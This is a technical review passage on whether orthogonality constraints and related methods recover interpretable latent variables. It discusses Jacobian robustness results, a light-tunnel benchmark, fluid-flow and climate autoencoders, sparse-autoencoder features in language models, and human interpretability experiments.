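*DSReg* proves that small errors in the estimated Jacobian lead to small errors in the rotation that the method chooses. The theorem assumes that the encoder has already recovered the latents up to a rotation, and it counts only those Jacobian entries that exceed a threshold τ. Let e be the largest error in any row of the Jacobian, and let τ be larger than e. The chosen rotation is then close to the correct one if

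τ + e < σ × margin.

Here σ measures how strongly the weakest real dependency shows up in the Jacobian. The margin measures how much a clearly wrong rotation must change the pattern of dependencies.

The paper works out both constants for x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂ and x₂ = z₂ + sin z₂. Here σ is about 0.374, and the margin is 0.28 if the chosen rotation must be within about 16 degrees of the correct one. This requires τ + e to be below 0.105, and since τ must exceed e, the error e can be at most about 0.05. A rotation that is off by 16 degrees would still give an MCC of 0.96.

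The tests used exact latents multiplied by a random rotation. With 16 latents and distinct footprints, the MCC stayed above 0.99 when the researchers added Gaussian noise of up to 0.20 to the Jacobians. In a separate grid of 108 combinations of threshold and error, the method succeeded wherever the theorem guaranteed success, and in many other cases. The L1 version used in practice gave the same result in all but four combinations.

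These tests provide little evidence about the effects of camera noise. This noise would partly average out in the local regressions, but it would also disturb the encoder's latents, which are the inputs to those regressions. Random errors in the inputs make estimated slopes too small, and adding more data does not remove this bias.

Another test varied how linear the mixing was, because linear mixing breaks the no-cancellation assumption. Each observed variable was a weighted average of a linear function, with weight 1 − γ, and a nonlinear one, with weight γ. At γ = 0, the method returned blended latents. In these simulations, a modest amount of nonlinearity was enough to mostly separate them. The MCC reached 0.9 at γ of about 0.1 and was close to its maximum by 0.35.

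### Mixing that is close to a local isometry

*Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) gives the main robustness result for constraints on the geometry of the mixing. It studies mixing functions that are close to a local isometry. A local isometry preserves the length of every small movement, so the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular and all have length 1.

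If two models of the same data are both exact local isometries, the map from one set of latents to the other preserves the length of every path. Across the whole latent space, that map must be a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift. Results on rigidity extend this to approximate isometries. If a map's Jacobian is close to some rotation at every point, the map must be close to a single rotation overall, so small local errors can't add up to a large bend. Buchholz and Schölkopf use such results to show that the latents can be recovered up to a linear map and a small error.

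They then study a mixing of the form x = Az + h(z), where A is a matrix and h is a small nonlinear perturbation. Linear ICA approximately recovers A and the independent latents. Together, the two steps give approximate component-wise recovery for almost isometric mixing if the latents are suitably non-Gaussian.

IMA's orthogonal Jacobian condition is much weaker than isometry because it lets the columns differ in length. The result on near-isometries therefore guarantees nothing about a model that is only close to orthogonal.

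### A soft penalty on a sheared mixing

In practice, modellers often use orthogonality as a soft penalty, which raises the question of what it does when the true effects are not perpendicular. Consider the mixing

x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂.

This is a simplified version of the two-frame pendulum. The pendulum's angle is x₂ = z₂ in the first frame and x₁ = z₁ + z₂ in the second, so z₁ is the change in angle between frames. The effects of z₁ and z₂ on (x₁, x₂) are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and the IMA contrast is 0.35.

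Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and consider models that return

ẑ₁ = z₁ and ẑ₂ = z₂ + uz₁

for some u between 0 and 1. In the decoder, the effects of the two learned latents are (1 − u, −u) and (1, 1), which are perpendicular at u = ½. But the model assumes that its latents are independent, and for u > 0 they aren't. This raises the average negative log-likelihood by u/2. With a penalty of weight λ, the total loss is

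u/2 + (λ/2) log(2 − 4u + 4u²).

| Penalty weight λ | Best u | Remaining contrast | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.49 | Below 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Exact orthogonality | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |

A weak penalty leaves the true latents unchanged, but a stronger one lowers the contrast by making the latents wrong. Judged by contrast alone, the last row would look like the best model. The threshold at λ = 0.5 is sharp because the uniform distribution has sharp edges. With smoother non-Gaussian distributions, even a small penalty would shift the latents slightly.

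For the pendulum, the error happens to be harmless. If the arm moves steadily, the learned ẑ₂ is its angle at a fraction u of the time between the frames. Exact orthogonality gives u = 1/2, so ẑ₂ is the angle halfway between them. A physicist could use that angle just as well as the angle in the first frame, but would be wrong to treat them as the same.

If z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussians of equal variance, any positive penalty weight rotates the learned latents by 32 degrees, which gives an MCC of 0.85. This happens because rotating the latents does not worsen the fit, and this particular rotation makes their effects perpendicular.

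A smaller shear makes this worse. For x₁ = z₁ + 0.1z₂ and x₂ = z₂, the true contrast is 0.005, but the penalty selects a rotation of 44 degrees, and the MCC falls to 0.72. The two effects are almost equally strong, so the slight shear determines the orthogonal axes, just as tiny differences in variance determine the axes in PCA. With uniform latents and the same shear, the true latents would remain the best of the family ẑ₂ = z₂ + uz₁ for weights up to 5. A slightly wrong orthogonality assumption does less harm when something else, such as non-Gaussian latents, also identifies the axes.

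*DSReg* suggests penalizing both non-perpendicular effects and shared footprints, so that each condition can compensate where the other holds only approximately. It does not establish when this would work. In the last Gaussian example, counting active dependencies would rule out the 44-degree rotation, which has four. It would not distinguish the true latents from a pair rotated by about 6 degrees, because both pairs have three.

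## Evidence from real systems and human readers

Noise, missing information and imperfect training usually occur together when the data come from a physical apparatus, but few such datasets include the true latents. Most of the ten earlier benchmarks listed in *CausalVerse* (2025) consist of rendered or simulated scenes, and one, a set of biology videos, has no ground truth. The light tunnel is an exception because its true latents are its control settings. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used it in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* to test three methods of causal representation learning (CRL), which aims to recover latents that may influence each other.

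### The light tunnel

The tunnel is a long chamber that contains a light source, two polarizing filters on rotating frames, and a camera behind the filters. The five controls are the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the filter angles θ₁ and θ₂. Other sensors measure the light intensity at three positions, the current drawn by the LEDs, and the filter angles. The researchers choose the settings, so any causal relationships among the latents are artificial. The experiment therefore tests only assumptions about the mixing function.

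Pixel values rise almost linearly with LED brightness until the camera overexposes. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀, where β₀ accounts for light that leaks through crossed filters. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames create a halo that reveals each angle separately. Gamella and colleagues clarified in a revision that different settings therefore give different images. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the settings of new images with an R² of 0.976, so the images contain the information needed to recover the settings.

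The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, the camera adds its own noise, and the filter angles change the relative strength of the two. The noise therefore depends on the latents, as it did with the shaking camera in the previous section.

The three methods use different kinds of extra information:

- *Contrastive CRL* compares images taken under normal conditions with images from five experiments, each of which shifts the average of one control.
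- *Multiview CRL* looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common, such as a camera image and the reading of an angle sensor.
- *CITRIS*, which separated two pendulums in the first section, uses a time series and a record of which control the experimenters changed at each step. It is the only one of the three with a transition model.

Gamella and colleagues generated data to match each method's assumptions about the latents. They also repeated every test with simulated images, which a small neural network produced from the same settings without noise. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

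| Method | Measure | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | MCC | 0.285 ± 0.054 | 0.891 ± 0.005 |
| Contrastive CRL | Errors in the causal graph | 7.6 ± 0.9 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |
| CITRIS | R² for the factor assigned to each group of latents | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.07 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² for another factor | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.64 ± 0.11 |

A random rotation of five independent factors would have an MCC of about 0.7. The score of 0.285 therefore suggests that Contrastive CRL lost much of the information in the real images, or encoded it very nonlinearly, rather than merely mixing the factors. Searching 54 combinations of settings did not solve the problem.

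Multiview CRL had one success, recovering the three LED settings from the images and the light sensors with R² values of roughly 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. It did worse when the images were paired with an angle sensor, where R² for the angle was usually between 0.3 and 0.45 in the hyperparameter search. This task should have been easier, because the sensor's reading is almost a linear function of the angle. The sensor's encoder worked, but the image encoder missed the angle. An identical image encoder reached an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels, so the network could represent the angle but did not learn to do so without them.

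Gamella and colleagues distinguish two causes of failure, wrong assumptions and poor optimization. They attribute Contrastive CRL's failure to the noise in the real mixing, since the method worked on noiseless simulated images. They suspect a combination of the two causes for the other two methods, which did about equally badly on real and simulated images. The noise explanation is plausible but not certain, because the simulator also smooths out fine details of the halo. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would show whether noise alone makes Contrastive CRL fail.

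None of the three methods constrains the Jacobian, so the test does not measure the effect of orthogonality, but the optics suggest what that effect would be. Apart from the halo, a small turn of one filter has exactly the opposite effect on the pixels from the same turn of the other. The two columns of the Jacobian are therefore nearly parallel, so the filter angles strongly violate the orthogonality condition even though an experimenter can set them separately. An orthogonality penalty would probably favour the sum and difference of the angles over the angles themselves, because the difference controls the dimming and the sum changes only the halo.

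### Orthogonal latents in fluid dynamics

Researchers in fluid dynamics often describe orthogonal latents as interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review of the wider field, credits a seminal paper with showing that encouraging orthogonality between latent dimensions makes representations more interpretable. The association comes partly from proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), which is essentially PCA applied to snapshots of a flow. Researchers rank its orthogonal components, called modes, by energy. Autoencoders reach the same accuracy with fewer latents, but the latents of an ordinary autoencoder are neither orthogonal nor ranked.

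The best-known result comes from Eivazi and colleagues, who trained a β-VAE on a simulated turbulent flow between two obstacles on a wall. Vinuesa (2023), in *Perspectives on predicting and controlling turbulent flows through deep learning*, reports that five latents recovered almost 90% of the flow's energy, compared with about 30% for five POD modes. The latents were 99.2% orthogonal, as measured by their correlation matrix. Two other autoencoders scored below 90% on orthogonality, and Vinuesa sees no distinct physical patterns in their modes. The β-VAE's modes resemble those from POD, with large-scale vortex shedding and finer turbulent fluctuations.

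"Orthogonal" here means that the latents are uncorrelated, but they can still be mixtures of the underlying variables. The percentage exaggerates differences between models. If it is the determinant of the correlation matrix, a common measure in this field, then 99.2% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.03 between two of the five latents, and 90% to about 0.1. Such a small difference alone seems unlikely to make one set of latents readable and another not. A β-VAE's diagonal noise also pushes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian towards right angles, which may matter more, but the correlation matrix does not measure this effect.

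*β-Variational autoencoders and transformers for reduced-order modelling of fluid flows* (Solera-Rico, Sanmiguel Vila and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to simulated flow past two flat plates. In the periodic case, two latents had a correlation of 0.0015 and captured 97.5% of the energy, compared with 98.4% for two POD modes. In a chaotic case, a β-VAE with 20 latents captured 89.8% on the training data and 80.1% on test data. With ten latents, the figures were 82.0% and 61.6%. The evidence for interpretability was that the modes looked like POD modes and their strengths varied at the same characteristic frequencies.

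The periodic case shows why this evidence can't identify the latents. The state of a periodic flow depends only on the phase φ of its cycle, which two latents such as cos φ and sin φ can represent. These are uncorrelated, but so are cos(φ + δ) and sin(φ + δ) for any δ. Changing δ rotates the latents without changing their frequencies, and is equivalent to choosing a different start time. POD has the same ambiguity when two modes have equal energy.

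### Autoencoders without noise

Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders*, compared the β-VAE with two autoencoders that add no noise. If Z is the matrix of latents for a batch of snapshots, with one column per latent, the orthogonal autoencoder adds a penalty proportional to

‖ZᵀZ − I‖².

The uncorrelated autoencoder replaces ZᵀZ with the latents' correlation matrix R. Neither penalty restricts the decoder. The main difference is that the penalty on ZᵀZ fixes the scale of every latent, which makes it hard for the model to switch off unneeded latents.

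On the same periodic flow, the uncorrelated autoencoder was the easiest to train. It worked with every penalty weight from 0.00001 to 1, while the β-VAE failed to learn the flow when β was 0.01 or higher. When given ten latents, the uncorrelated autoencoder used only two of them at the higher penalty weights. The number used by the orthogonal autoencoder did not clearly settle at two.

To interpret the latents, Schwarz and colleagues varied one at a time and looked at the decoded flow. One latent seemed to shift the pattern of horizontal velocity horizontally, and the other seemed to shift it vertically. But the latents of a periodic flow can only lie on a closed loop. Varying one across its whole range while holding the other fixed takes them off that loop, so some of the decoded pictures show flows that the simulation never produced and may reveal more about how the decoder extrapolates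 than about the fluid.

The second application was ditching, the emergency landing of an aircraft on water. The data were simulated loads on a fuselage about the size of an Airbus A320's, from 323 training runs with different initial velocities. The correlation determinant was 0.014 for an ordinary autoencoder with ten latents and close to 1 for the uncorrelated autoencoder, whose latents appeared to correspond to phases of the impact. The most active latent produced the narrow crescent of pressure typical of the late phase, and the second produced the loads of the early phase.

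Schwarz and colleagues checked this by setting latents to zero in one simulated landing. Without the late-phase latent, the model could no longer reproduce the 16th time step, but it still reproduced the 10th. Removing the early-phase latent had the opposite effect. These results are stronger evidence than visual likeness. A model with 100 latents also learned similar leading modes, so the modes do not seem to be an accident of one run.

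Yet the phases of a landing need not be separate factors. They could all be functions of the time since impact, which an encoder can split into several uncorrelated latents that each respond at a different stage. The initial horizontal and vertical velocities were known inputs to the simulations, but the analysis does not compare the latents with them. Latents can also be nearly uncorrelated and still be hard to interpret. At the chosen setting, the orthogonal autoencoder's determinant was about 0.9, but its modes were noisier and mostly harder to match to a phase.

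### Latents of the climate

In *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024) looked for latents that stay constant within a trajectory. They trained an encoder on sets of related trajectories and required part of the representation to be the same whenever the trajectories shared a property. They did not use an orthogonality constraint.

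One test used a wind simulator in which the thickness of an atmospheric layer was known. The model had 12 latents in three blocks of four. A classifier predicted the thickness category with almost 100% accuracy from the block that should contain it, but 50% to 60% from the other blocks. This is good evidence that the intended block contained the information, although its four latents could still be mixed together.

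The true latents were not available for real sea-surface temperatures, so the researchers tested whether the shared latents could predict the climate zone (tropical, temperate or polar). Each training pair came from nearby places at the same latitude. The two versions of the method were about 90% accurate, compared with 47% and 70% for two alternatives. On a strip of longitudes left out of the classifier's training, the two versions were 82% and 86% accurate. But latitude determines the climate zone, and the researchers had used latitude to choose the pairs, so the result shows only that the encoder learned what the pairing was designed to teach it.

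In a second check, Yao, Muller and Locatello estimated how the effect of being in a polar instead of a tropical zone changed between 1990 and 2020. Their learned latents gave a noisy upward trend, which they interpret as a sign of global warming, while latents without an identifiability guarantee gave no clear pattern. This is weak evidence, because the true size of the effect is unknown. The estimate also relies on comparing polar and tropical places with similar latents, and there are no such places if the latents encode latitude well.

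### Naming latents after the variables they affect

Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues (2026) state in *MOSAIC* that identifiability does not imply interpretability. A theorem may guarantee that a latent tracks one true factor without showing which one. But scientific measurements usually have names, such as the temperature at a location or the distance between two parts of a molecule. MOSAIC therefore describes each latent by the named measurements it affects.

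Training has two stages. The first learns the latents with a VAE whose transition depends on a regime, such as whether a molecule is folded. The second freezes the encoder and replaces the decoder with a sum of small networks, one per latent. A penalty encourages each latent to affect only a few measurements. The influence of latent j on measurement i is

|fⱼ(+1)ᵢ − fⱼ(−1)ᵢ|,

where fⱼ is the small network for that latent. This score misses symmetric effects, since a measurement that depends on the square of the latent has the same value at +1 and −1. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a different score for such cases.

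On synthetic data with known factors, MOSAIC had an MCC of 0.91, and 98% of the measurements it listed for the three latents most associated with the regime were correct. TDRL, an existing temporal method, had an MCC of 0.85, but its latents affected so many measurements that it scored zero on the second test. Keeping only each latent's three strongest effects raised that score to 44%. So a model can recover latents fairly well and still give a scientist little help in naming them.

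For the other datasets, Fan and colleagues chose the latent most strongly associated with the regime and compared its measurements with what specialists would expect.

| Data | Regimes | Outside knowledge used as a check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA hairpin | Closing base pair intact or disrupted | Earlier work linking this pair to motion of the loop | 88% of the top 8 measurements in the loop |
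| HP35 protein | One helix folded or unfolded | Which measurements belong to that helix | 30 of the top 40 in the helix |
| Sea temperatures | El Niño state, defined at one location | The equatorial Pacific region | Expected group first in all 3 runs |
| Solar wind | Geomagnetic conditions | Geomagnetic and coupling variables | Expected group first in all 3 runs |
| Chemical plant | Faults | Variables of the stripper, a unit downstream | Expected group first in all 3 runs |

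The sea temperatures and solar wind are measurements of real systems, while the other three datasets come from simulators. The molecular results are the most informative, because random choices would place only about 29% of the RNA measurements in the loop and 30% of the protein measurements in the helix. When Fan and colleagues redefined the RNA regimes by contacts in the stem, the selected latent shifted to the stem, so the method does not just favour the loop.

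The last three rows are much easier tests. That part of the study used four datasets, including a synthetic fusion reactor, and two linear methods, sparse PCA and FastICA, also found the expected group in every run on three of them. In some solar-wind runs, MOSAIC's top-ranked group had hardly more influence than the second. Agreement with specialists is also a limited check, because it cannot confirm a mechanism they don't already expect.

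Ordinary PCA, the only method in the comparison that imposes perpendicular components, did worse. Only 16 of its top 40 protein measurements were in the helix, and on the solar-wind and climate data it selected the variables with the most variance instead of those related to the regime. PCA is also linear and ignores time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of orthogonality, but it shows that perpendicular, uncorrelated components can be less useful to a scientist than sparse ones.

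### Separate features in language models

If a latent corresponds to a concept, adjusting the latent should also change that concept and no other. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known. They then trained sparse autoencoders to extract features from the models' internal activity.

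The features looked well separated on correlational measures. Disentanglement scores were high, so most features tracked a single concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. The researchers then set the feature most correlated with each concept to five times its maximum value and used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how every concept changed.

The interventions were much less selective than one would expect from the scores. Selectivity was the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the autoencoder, the language model and the correlation between concepts in the training data. A value of 0.25 means the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. Some individual features were much more selective.

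Mueller and colleagues also adjusted two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so the features did not interact. But any linear decoder has this property, even if its latents are 45-degree blends, so two features can have additive effects while each changes several concepts.

The paper warns that optimizing for orthogonal features may not recover independent mechanisms. It did not compare models with and without an orthogonality penalty, and its generated sentences are much simpler than ordinary text. Very strong interventions may also push a model into states it never normally reaches. Even so, the warning applies to methods such as Orthogonal JEPA, which makes directions in the latent space perpendicular without testing the effect of changing one of them.

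### Experiments with people

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment with human readers. Participants see two outputs of a generative model, such as two images, and a slider or other control for each latent. They adjust the controls until the first output is close enough to the second. They may move on if they haven't succeeded within a set time. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) lists the measures: completion rate, response time, distance moved on the sliders, accumulated error and self-reported difficulty.

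The 45-degree blends illustrate what this task measures. To change a pendulum's angle by one unit without changing its velocity, a user with the true latents moves one slider by one unit. With the blends, the user has to work out that both sliders must move together, then move each by 0.71. With more latents, finding the right combination by trial and error quickly becomes difficult.

Ross and colleagues used three datasets: simple shapes (dSprites), handwritten digits, and curves that each combine a straight line and a sine wave (Sinelines). For the shapes and curves, they compared a model that used the true factors with an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE. They ran large experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk and smaller studies in which participants thought aloud.

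The task distinguished entangled from disentangled models much more reliably than a simpler task in which participants guessed the value of a single hidden latent. It also revealed differences between learning methods on the handwritten digits, which have no known factors. Ross and colleagues conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. Their results are the best available evidence that separating latents helps people interpret models.

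The study provides less evidence about orthogonality. Its most relevant comparison is between an autoencoder and a VAE, because a VAE's diagonal noise favours an orthogonal Jacobian. But the VAE also adds a prior and random codes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of orthogonality. The models also generate whole images or curves rather than predicting how a state will change. Finally, the task rewards latents that are easy to control, whether or not they are the true factors. For example, people might control a ball's position on a field equally well with Cartesian and polar coordinates.

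Newer studies mostly ask people to judge explanations of images. In *InfoDisent* (2024), 60 participants per dataset each answered 20 questions about photographs and a classifier's explanations. In one study, participants saw explanations for the classifier's two leading classes and understood its decisions significantly better than chance. This does not show that disentangled explanations are better than entangled ones. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) used three smaller studies, with 21 to 23 participants each, who compared explanations, chose relevant concepts and rated descriptions. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) found a positive relationship between disentanglement and interpretability, but it measured interpretability with an algorithm that attributes outputs to features, without human readers.

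None of these experiments tests an orthogonality constraint in a dynamical model, and no published experiment seems to. Ross and colleagues' task would be easy to adapt. Two groups of participants could match a short video of a pendulum using sliders that control a model's latents. Each group would use a different model, and the two models would differ only in the orthogonality penalty and forecast equally well. A third group could use a randomly rotated copy of one model's latents. The rotation would preserve all the information, so any difference in performance between the rotated and unrotated versions would come from the choice of axes.
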